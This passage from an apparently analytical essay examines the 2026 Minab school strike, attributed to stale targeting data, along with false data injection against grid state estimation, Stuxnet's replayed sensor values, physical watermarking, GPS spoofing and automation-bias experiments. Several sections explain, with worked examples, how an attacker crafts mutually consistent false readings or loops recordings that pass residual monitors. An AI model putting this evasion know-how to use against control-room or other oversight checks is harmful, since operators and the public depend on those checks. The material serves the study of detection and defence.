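According to Straight Arrow News's summary of a July 2026 CNN report, warnings in the Pentagon's targeting systems indicated that some records on Iran were outdated and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of the three cited "expediency" in the rush to build target lists. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that the sources thought overriding the warnings had directly contributed to the strike on the school. On this account, the check for stale data worked, but commanders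 could override it.

Bloomberg reported in September that some Central Command personnel had relied on their software, Maven, to flag stale information or inconsistencies, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. It is not clear why the personnel expected this of Maven. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed Maven had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The personnel's reliance on Maven resembles automation bias and the practice at Buncefield, where supervisors took a silent alarm as permission to keep filling a tank.

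The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are hard to reconcile. If the targeting systems displayed warnings about old records, staff had some reason to expect such warnings, and the failure was ignoring them. If Maven displayed none, it is hard to say what the commanders overrode. One guess is that the warnings appeared in the older databases but did not carry over into Maven, so senior commanders knew about them in general while the staff preparing individual targets saw none. The remedy depends on what happened. Users who took the absence of a warning to mean that a record was current need to learn what the software does not check. If commanders dismissed warnings, they need a system that makes warnings harder to dismiss.

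Almost all of this evidence comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. Each explanation puts most of the blame on a different group (the intelligence agency, the commanders or the staff who used Maven), and the public cannot tell which group a source belongs to. CNN's sources said that the outside officer leading the inquiry had submitted a report to Central Command in April, and that nobody had ordered the DIA's usual full review of the imagery and other intelligence after the strike. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

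Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave a different account in the main statement on the record. The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that he told Congress in May that the school sat on an active Iranian cruise missile site. If he is right, the military classification of the wider area was still partly correct. That would not show that the school itself was correctly classified, and an attacker has to verify the building it intends to hit.

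In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the mission's parent body, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Just Security had argued earlier that a mistake caused by outdated data would breach the duty to take precautions, but would probably not be a war crime under the Rome Statute without intent. It added that commanders could hardly be liable unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The warnings that CNN later described were about old records in general and did not identify this building as a school.

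The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intend to wait until after the elections to release the Pentagon's own findings, although the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to release the report. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

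### Human analysts or software

Critics blamed AI within days of the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, disagrees, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. A fixed site such as the Minab base would have come from a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but without that comparison they had little reason to doubt the entry. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search could have turned up the school.

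He is right that people created the wrong record, and nobody has shown that software chose the target by itself. But later reporting weakens the claim that analysts failed to notice the school, since at least one saw the changes in 2019. AI's ability to find a school online also helps only if someone has set it to look. Maven included large language models before the strike, among them Anthropic's Claude, which scanned and summarised documents. A model that summarises a file containing an old label will usually repeat it, and AI agents have the same problem.

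Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the target list as generated by AI, though it calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Just Security raises the possibility that the software made the old classification look better supported by analysis than it was. That could happen if several of Maven's data sources had copied the same DIA entry, because their agreement would look like confirmation even though it rested on one observation from years ago.

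Speed is a stronger objection to the way Central Command used the software. When a program prepares a list of targets in minutes, the time left to check each one depends on the number of reviewers. Ten reviewers working 48 hours without a break could give each of 1,000 targets just under half an hour. That might be enough to compare two satellite images, but not to investigate everything the reviewers found.

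The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have checked the site for civilians. Its civilian harm mitigation teams map where civilians live and work around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth had reduced many of these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No member reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear whether a review would have raised the alarm, but reviewers would have begun by asking who was there, which someone reading the targeting entry had no particular reason to ask. Target vetting, another optional procedure, checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has said publicly whether Central Command carried it out.

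### What a freshness check would need

A check for stale data needs the date of the observation behind each claim. Suppose an entry lists a building as military based on a 2013 image, and a reviewer approves it in 2025 without a new image. In 2026, the last review is a year old, but the evidence is 13 years old. The 1997 map of Belgrade had the same defect. A single date for the whole entry isn't enough, because correcting a telephone number could make the classification look new.

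Each date then needs an expiry rule, which depends on how quickly the facts change and how many errors are tolerable. With the invented rate of one change in 200 a year, keeping the share of wrong entries below one in 1,000 means renewing each entry about every ten weeks, even if reviewers catch every change. For 1,000 sites, that is almost 100 comparisons a week. A building's coordinates could be renewed much less often. Whether there are children inside can change within the hour, so no database entry can show whether they are there now, and someone has to look shortly before the strike.

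The databases also need a link, so that a note in one tool appears beside the entry for the same building in another. This is hard because one database may identify the building by its coordinates, another by its address and a third by its old military name. Analysts' notes also sometimes turn out to be wrong, so a note should not change the classification automatically. It could mark the entry as disputed until someone has compared it with new evidence, which in 2019 would have taken one look at a satellite image.

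Lastly, an expired or disputed entry has to block the strike. CNN's account suggests that a warning achieves little if a commander can dismiss it and carry on. However, a war may begin when half the list has expired, and a commander may have good reasons to strike before the enemy can respond. People will also stop reading the warnings if so many entries carry them, as happened with the dozens of alarms that were always lit at Three Mile Island. A block is therefore practical only if there are enough analysts to renew the entries beforehand. There could still be an override, but it should require a recent image and the name of the person who examined it. This would delay the strike only briefly, and a building cannot move in the meantime.

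An expired record that protects a place should instead stay in force while someone checks whether it is still correct. If the entry for the Chinese embassy's old address had been deleted when it expired, neither the old address nor the new one would have been protected. Asking the American diplomats who had visited the embassy could have been enough to find out that it had moved. But a rule about the age of records would not have caught the officer's wrong estimate of the arms agency's location, because that estimate was recent.

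### Changes at Central Command

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's coverage. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

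Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst may remove a school from one target list while the old entry stays in the database, where another planner could use it. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect bad intelligence to cause deadly errors. None of the changes reported so far would block a strike because the target's record had expired.

The anomalies caught so far are weak evidence of how well Maven's new functions work, because nobody knows how many they missed. Central Command could measure this by planting test entries in a copy of the database, such as schools and hospitals with old military labels, and counting how many of them Maven flags. The result would matter more now than before the strike, because staff who already expected Maven to find stale records, without any clear reason, now have one and may be even less likely to check for themselves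 when it flags nothing.

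## Deliberately falsified measurements and the limits of detecting them

Unlike the people who kept the American target databases, an attacker who falsifies measurements means to mislead and can choose numbers that pass the checks. At Texas City, a mass balance would have exposed the overfilled tower because accidental errors seldom cancel, but an attacker who controls enough of the readings can make them balance.

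### Checking measurements against each other

Power grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so a program uses readings from many meters to estimate the *state*, the set of unknown quantities that describes the whole system. A fuel tank is a simpler example. Let *x*₁ be the flow into the tank and *x*₂ the flow out, in cubic metres a minute. One meter measures *x*₁, another measures *x*₂, and a level gauge gives the rate at which the tank gains fuel, *x*₁ − *x*₂. Readings of 10, 4 and 6 agree because 10 − 4 = 6.

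In general, if *z* is the list of readings and *x* the list of unknowns,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *H* is a table of numbers giving how much each unknown contributes to each reading, and *e* is the list of measurement errors. For the tank, the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). With more readings than unknowns, usually no *x* fits all of them exactly. The *least-squares estimate*, written *x̂*, is the one that makes the squared differences between the readings and the predictions *Hx̂* add up to as little as possible. If all the meters are equally accurate, it is

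*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*

For the tank's inflow, the formula comes down to two-thirds of the first reading plus one-third of the sum of the other two. The *residual* of a reading is the measured value minus the predicted one. Suppose the true flows are 10 and 4:

| Readings | Estimated inflow and outflow | Residuals | What is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 6 | 10 and 4 | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |
| 12, 4, 6 | 11.33 and 4.67 | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | First reading |
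| 10, 2, 6 | 9.33 and 2.67 | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | Second reading |
| 10, 4, 4 | 9.33 and 4.67 | 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | Third reading |
| 12, 4, 8 | 12 and 4 | 0, 0, 0 | First and third readings |

A false reading of 12 on the first meter leaves a residual of 0.67 in size on all three. The program can detect that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault, because a fault in either of the others can leave exactly the same residuals. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) distinguishes detecting bad data from identifying it. To identify a bad reading, grid software often adjusts each residual for how much it normally varies, removes the reading with the largest adjusted residual, and estimates again. In the tank, the three residuals are always equal in size, so this method cannot identify the false reading.

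Real meters are noisy, so the program raises an alarm only if the sum of the squared residuals exceeds a threshold. Suppose each meter's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum for the second row is 1.33. A threshold of 0.96 would detect the false reading, but 5% of unfalsified sets of readings would also exceed it. Raising the threshold to 1.66 would reduce false alarms to 1% but miss the false reading. If the program makes one estimate a minute, the lower threshold would cause 72 false alarms a day and the higher one about 14.

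### False readings that agree

The last row of the table is more serious because no threshold would help. The readings 12, 4 and 8 are exactly what a tank with an inflow of 12 would produce. An attacker could do more harm by lowering the same two readings instead, giving 8, 4 and 4. If the tank has room for 300 cubic metres, the operator would then expect it to fill in 75 minutes, but it would fill in 50.

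Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that every system of this kind has such blind spots. Let *a* be the list of amounts that an attacker adds to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*, the false readings are exactly those that the meters would give if the true state had shifted by *c*. The estimate then shifts by *c* as well, from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

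(*z* + *a*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* + (*a* − *Hc*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This equals the residual of the true readings, so if they passed the test, the false ones pass too. In the tank example, the false readings 12, 4 and 8 come from *c* = (2, 0), which gives *a* = (2, 0, 2). *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) describes the residual as a fixed matrix multiplied by the readings, and that matrix turns anything of the form *Hc* into zeros. A better analysis of the residuals therefore cannot help. Engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings with related errors, but Liu and colleagues point out that those methods begin with the same test.

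The attacker must know *H*, which depends on how the grid is connected and on the electrical properties of its lines, information that outsiders cannot easily get. The attacker must also alter the right meters, or their messages, before the control room uses the readings. Liu and colleagues call these strong requirements, but the attacker may need to alter only a few meters. In their simulation of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, falsifying the estimate of one chosen unknown by a chosen amount required altering only ten meters in most cases.

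Their proof uses a linear approximation of how power flows, but using the more accurate nonlinear equations would not necessarily expose the attack. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that false readings that satisfy the nonlinear equations can also look normal to a residual test. The test measures only whether the readings are consistent with each other, and many different states of the system would produce consistent readings.

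### Protecting some of the meters

The usual reply is that operators don't have to protect every meter. If an attacker cannot alter a meter, its entry in *a* must be zero. If the tank's operators protect the first two meters, then *c*₁ = 0 and *c*₂ = 0, so *a* = *Hc* is zero and no attack of this form is possible. Protecting any two of the three meters would have the same effect. If they protect only the first, an attacker can still choose *c*₂ and produce the consistent false readings 10, 6 and 4.

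In general, the protected meters must be enough to determine the state by themselves. That requires at least as many meters as unknowns, each adding information the others don't provide. The test grid has an unknown voltage angle at each of its 300 nodes except a reference node, so 299 well-placed meters, about 27% of the total, could be enough.

This prevents the perfectly consistent attack but not every harmful one. If the first two meters are protected, an attacker can still change the third by an amount small enough to pass as noise. With the 1% threshold above, a change of up to 2.2 passes when the other readings are exact, and it shifts both estimated flows by up to about 0.7. The operators also have to be right about which meters are protected. A locked cabinet and signed messages don't stop someone from interfering with the pipe in front of the sensor, and protected meters can still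 break down.

### Recovering the state when some sensors are false

A control room can sometimes work out the true state without knowing in advance which sensors to trust. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the exact condition. When an attacker can send any values from a fixed set of up to *s* sensors, the control room can recover the state if and only if any two different states would give different readings on more than 2*s* sensors.

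In symbols, let *d* be the difference between two states, *C* the table that turns a state into readings (*H* in the earlier notation), and *A* the table that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. The *support* of a list, supp, is the set of positions where it is not zero. With readings from the start up to step *k*, the condition is

|supp(*Cd*) ∪ supp(*CAd*) ∪ … ∪ supp(*CA*ᵏ*d*)| > 2*s* for every *d* ≠ 0

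The tank with three sensors, considered at a single moment with *s* = 1, shows why the number must be more than 2*s*. Flows of 10 and 4 give the readings 10, 4, 6, and flows of 12 and 4 give 12, 4, 8. These readings differ on only two sensors. If the control room receives 12, 4, 6, either the flows are 10 and 4 and the first sensor is false, or they are 12 and 4 and the third sensor is false. Each explanation involves one false sensor, so no calculation can decide between them.

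Adding a fourth sensor that measures *x*₁ + *x*₂ solves this. (A real tank has no obvious gauge for this sum, but a meter that counts all the fuel passing through a site might provide it.) Any change in the state now alters at least three of the four readings. If the true readings are 10, 4, 6, 14 and the attacker changes the first to 12, only the flows 10 and 4 match three of the four sensors, so the control room can both detect the false reading and correct it.

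An attacker who controls two sensors can defeat this arrangement. If the readings are 12, 4, 8 and 14, the control room would conclude that the flows are 12 and 4 and that the fourth sensor is faulty, when the fourth is correct and the first and third are false. Two frozen vanes outvoted the working one at Perpignan in much the same way. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a system can never tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors. When every sensor measures the same quantity, tolerating *s* false sensors requires at least 2*s* + 1 sensors, the same number that majority voting and the median need.

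Observing the system for longer can help, because a difference in its state that does not affect a sensor's reading at first may affect it later. For almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, enough time steps raise the share of falsified sensors that can be tolerated to its maximum of just under half. However, engineers do not design systems at random, so a particular plant may be an exception. Checking a plant's tolerance can take a lot of computation, because the straightforward method may have to test every possible set of sensors, and 40 sensors have about a trillion possible sets.

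Finding the true state can be just as slow. A faster method picks the state with the smallest sum of absolute differences between readings and predictions, but it requires a stricter condition than the one above. If the attacker changes the fourth reading from 14 to 18, the true flows of 10 and 4 leave a total difference of 4, and so do flows of 12 and 6. The faster method cannot choose between them, although the slower search would have found the single false sensor. The exact condition also does not account for ordinary noise, so in practice the control room gets an approximate state at best.

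### Recorded values at Natanz

An attacker can produce consistent false readings without calculating them, by recording true readings and playing them back. The best-documented industrial example is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant used thousands of fragile centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed and are linked in groups called cascades. Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, analysed the code and found two separate attacks, only the earlier of which used recordings (*To Kill a Centrifuge*, 2013).

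That attack was designed to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The software placed itself between the sensors and the plant's control program, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, and repeated them in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The control program kept running on these false inputs, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The control-room screens and any software alarms also received the looped values, so they would have indicated normal operation while the pressure rose. The attackers also had to deal with separate controllers that read pressure directly. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attackers changed the calibration so that these controllers treated any pressure as normal.

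The later attack, which an antivirus company discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges. Most accounts of Stuxnet attribute the replay to this attack, but Langner says they are wrong. The attack suspended the control program, which normally copied the current speeds into the memory that any monitoring screens would read. The memory therefore kept the old speeds, which were real readings but out of date. They looked right because the centrifuges normally turn at a constant speed.

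In one version of the speed attack, all 164 centrifuges in a cascade slowed from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a stop and then sped up again. Langner argues that experienced staff in the hall could have noticed this by ear, without relying on any equipment, if they had taken off their ear protection.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Langner notes that nobody has published how many controllers it infected, and that the troubles recorded at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* dates a major problem with at least 11 cascades to between November 2009 and late January 2010, which fits the speed attack better than the pressure attack. Up to 10% of centrifuges of this type broke each year anyway, according to officials close to the IAEA,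 so staff had an innocent explanation for extra failures. The code is strong evidence that someone built a system to show operators recorded values, but there is much weaker evidence that operators watched those values while centrifuges broke.

A program that searched for repeated sequences could have found the 21-second loop, because noise in real readings almost never repeats exactly. A longer recording would be harder to find this way.

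### Watermarks in the control signal

A replayed recording of a healthy plant usually passes a residual test because its readings are consistent with one another. A control room may detect more replays if it also predicts each reading from its own model of the plant. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of system. In some, any mismatch between the model and the recording grows over time, so a long replay becomes detectable. In others, the mismatch fades, and the test becomes useless because the recording soon fits the model as well as live readings would.

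The engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy for these systems, *physical watermarking*. The controller adds small random changes to its commands, such as slightly opening or closing a valve, and keeps them secret. It then checks whether the readings respond to them. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) writes this as

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *B*φₖ + *w*ₖ

where φₖ is the random change at step *k*, *B* describes how it affects the plant, and *w*ₖ is ordinary disturbance. A live reading contains a trace of the latest random change. A recording contains traces of old ones, which have nothing to do with the changes the controller is making now.

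Suppose the controller adds +1 or −1 at random at each step, and each reading responds by the same amount, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The response is too small to see in a single reading, but the controller can multiply each reading's deviation from normal by the change it made and average the results. This average tends towards 1 if the readings are live and 0 if they are a replayed recording. After 400 steps, chance moves the average by about 0.25 in either case. An alarm that sounds when the average is below 0.5 would miss a replay about 2% of the time and sound about as often when nothing was wrong.

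The random changes used for this check continuously disturb the process the controller is trying to steady, whether or not anyone attacks the plant. Doubling them to +2 and −2 cuts the time needed from 400 steps to 100, but it quadruples the variance they add. Engineers often measure performance loss by the square of the deviations, and by that measure the loss from the check also quadruples. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the design problem as choosing the watermark that gives the best chance of detection within a fixed limit on lost performance. Most of the theory covers linear systems with this squared measure, and work on other kinds is recent. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives a bound on the loss for nonlinear plants.

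A watermark is a set of random changes added to a plant's control signals, whose effects should then appear in the sensor readings. It would probably have exposed the looped recordings of sensor readings at Natanz if the checking program had run on a computer that the attackers did not control. It does not detect an attacker who adds a false amount to live readings, because those readings still contain the plant's response. It also fails if the attacker learns the random changes and can calculate how the plant would respond.

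### Detectors that learn what is normal

A machine-learning detector can use patterns that a grid's equations do not contain. The equations allow heavy demand at four in the morning, for example, but a model trained on past data could flag it as unusual. The attacker can still use false states, but only ones that are plausible for that time and place. A recording from a similar night would be among the most plausible.

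False alarms limit these detectors more than a reader might expect from their published detection rates. The plant data described at the start has a reading every 30 seconds, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about three false alarms a day. If the plant suffered one real attack in ten years, its staff would investigate some 10,500 false alarms for every real attack. To keep false alarms to one a month, the detector could raise only one in about 86,400 readings. A high detection rate measured at a false alarm rate of 1% or even 0.1% is therefore little evidence of how well the detector would work at a rate that staff could handle.

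### False positions for aircraft and ships

Falsified measurements are now routine in satellite navigation. A receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to estimate four unknowns: its three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth signal lets it calculate residuals and detect that one satellite is faulty, but it generally needs a sixth to identify and reject the faulty one. A transmitter that imitates all the satellites consistently can produce signals that agree on a false position, so the residuals don't reveal the falsification.

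The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls sending false GPS signals *spoofing*, as opposed to *jamming*, which only drowns out the real signals. FAA's *GPS Interference* explains that GPS signals are very weak and carry no authentication, and that most devices accept the signals they receive without checking them. Jamming usually produces a missing value, which a crew can notice, while spoofing can produce a wrong one. The guide reproduced in RNTF's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) warns that the effects of spoofing can start late and persist after the false signals stop.

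In 2003, experts at ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, did not consider spoofing a significant threat. They thought it was difficult and that normal procedures would detect it. ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters* (2026) agrees that spoofing was difficult at the time. It also reports that the agency's current safety plan lists interference as a precursor to three major kinds of accident: collisions in the air, loss of control, and flying a working aircraft into the ground.

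The most detailed official figures concern north-eastern Europe. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden counted the flights that interference from Russia affected in their airspace, and ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces the counts:

| Month in 2025 | Flights affected |
|---|---|
| January | 23,438 |
| February | 28,010 |
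| March | 29,877 |
| April | 41,282 |

The April figure was about 27% of all flights there, up from 7.5% in May 2024. The countries that made the complaint compiled these numbers, but the International Telecommunication Union separately concluded that the source was in Russian territory. ICAO's assembly endorsed the finding against Russia, along with one against North Korea, in October 2025 (ICAO, 2025).

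The table combines jamming and spoofing, so it does not show how many crews saw a false position. Reuters' *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) quotes a Finnish aviation official at the assembly, who described the reports as mostly jamming, with quite a bit of spoofing. The six countries did count spoofing separately for one transmitter near Rostov, which gave 293 flights false positions between November 2024 and February 2025. Those positions traced circles around the city. The official record is thin elsewhere. When ICAO's Asia-Pacific office asked countries for reports, only Thailand supplied a usable compilation, while India sent hundreds of separate forms that the office could not process.

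On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 ships, according to the shipping intelligence firm Windward. Some appeared to be at airports or on land (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Ships automatically broadcast their positions to avoid collisions, so a spoofed ship also sends a false position to every vessel nearby, though radar on those vessels would still show its true position.

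A false satellite position that puts a ship at an airport is easy to reject, but a small or gradual error is harder to detect. Aircraft can compare the satellite position with *inertial navigation*, which starts from a known point and adds up the aircraft's accelerations and turns. It needs no outside signal, but its errors accumulate. Suppose it can drift by 2 kilometres an hour. After three hours, the software must tolerate a disagreement of 6 kilometres to avoid false alarms. It would catch a sudden jump of 50 kilometres, but a false position that moved away from the true one by 1 kilometre an hour would stay within the tolerance. The comparison is also less reliable if the inertial system has been using satellite positions to correct its drift.

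One false signal can affect several instruments at once. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports that spoofing can disturb the map, the clocks and the weather radar, and can trigger a ground-proximity warning to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe height. John Franklin of EASA (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, writes that crews may not know at first whether the fault lies in their own aircraft or affects the wider airspace, and that comparing several navigation sources quickly increases their workload. Crews face the same problem as the control room with three equal residuals, but have less time to solve it.

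In its updated guide, the FAA tells pilots to check their position against sources that do not use satellites, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency gave mariners similar advice in October 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. The agency recommended practising with radar, landmarks, the stars and *dead reckoning* (estimating position from speed, heading and time).

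For aircraft, this depends on someone keeping the older radio beacons working. CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, has published guidelines for a minimum network of them. As with the meters chosen for protection, these beacons have to be enough to fix a position by themselves. The distance to one beacon places an aircraft on a circle, and the distance to a second usually narrows its position to two points. A third beacon, or a rough idea of where the aircraft was a few minutes earlier, shows which point is correct.

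## Human operators as the check on automated reports

Pilots can catch a spoofed satellite signal if they compare their satellite position with a radio beacon. Many arguments for automation assume that a person will check the software's report before anything happens and can intervene if it is wrong. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving people an automated aid that is usually right, along with accurate instruments that show when it is wrong.

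### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without computer advice. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

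Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. The table shows how many of the 100 events the average student in each group handled correctly, sorted by what the aid did:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
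|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments. (Skitka's discussion gives the first figure as 35%, which does not match the average she reports.) Students with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, and only one never did. The 6.0 in the last column is the total minus the other rows. It is high because students without the aid had no wrong advice to follow.

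The students with the aid did better overall. They handled about 11 more routine events correctly than the students without it, but about six fewer of the events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The aid does more harm than good if a mistake on one of those six events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on a routine event. That could easily be true in a real cockpit or plant, because the situations designers fail to foresee are often the dangerous ones.

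The students were also a poor check on the aid. A program that carried out every instruction from the aid would have handled 88 events correctly, and the students with the aid handled 88.7. They caught between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but mishandled five events on which the aid was right.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it detected 81% of events when it detected 94%. Those who felt they could leave responsibility for the task to the aid were much more likely to follow its wrong advice (a correlation of 0.66), and those who thought its advice was wrong more often followed less of the wrong advice. These correlations come from 39 people and cannot show whether the belief or the behaviour came first.

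Professionals make the same errors as the students working for course credit, who had little at stake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments up to that time and found these errors in experts as well as beginners. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced still fell from 82% to 46%.

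### Complacency, automation bias and ignored alarms

*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link complacency to missing advice and automation bias to wrong advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. For example, a tank operator shows complacency by doing other work because no alarm has sounded, and automation bias by opening a valve because the computer recommends it, without looking at the level.

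Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it can hide the cause of an error. Managers who see an operator as over-reliant tend to order more training, which does not address every cause. Sometimes the operator has learned from experience that the reports are usually right. If checking a report takes one minute and one report in 1,000 is wrong, the operator will spend almost 17 hours checking for each error found, even if they catch every one. That is probably too long for a warehouse stock count. It is worthwhile for a missile launch, but the operator will still find it hard to stay alert through 999 correct reports.

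Operators can also make the opposite error and ignore a true alarm. This is often called *alarm fatigue*, and it develops where most alarms are false. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, described earlier, complied less with an alert that gave more false alarms. Ignoring an alarm can be sensible if it is rarely true and a missed event would do little harm. But operators may learn this habit from minor alarms and apply it to a serious one.

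Advising operators to distrust the machine therefore reduces how often they accept false reports, but may increase how often they reject true ones. An employer who counts only the false reports that operators accepted will not notice this increase.

### The airliner that a crew reported as descending

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed about 290 people. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at speed had thrown books and equipment across the control room.

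The ship's radar tracked the airliner correctly from take-off. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with what crew members remembered. The recollections in this table come from several different people:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
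|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The airliner was climbing about 300 feet per mile, but the ship's crew were reporting that it was descending 1,000 feet per mile. Three things had to go wrong between the radar and the captain, William Rogers, for this error to reach him.

The first was the aircraft's identity. Soon after take-off, an operator received a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment did not follow the airliner automatically and kept interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas until he moved it by hand, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship received the code only once, but the operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen. In *The Fog of War*, US Navy historian Cox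 (2018) adds that a sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late. One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

The second error was about altitude, and the inquiry could not explain it. A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit. Cox's explanation is more mechanical. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The computer then switched the airliner to another ship's number for it, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots,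 which was true of the jet.

The inquiry's own timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the missiles were fired, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Afterwards the ship reported its target's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 380. But the confusion of numbers cannot explain everything, because the petty officer who made most of the reports of a descent also gave distances of 11, 10 and nine miles, which fitted the airliner and not the jet. Some of the remembered altitudes may also come from after the impact. One sailor said of 7,800 feet, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind," and the wreckage passed through that altitude as it fell.

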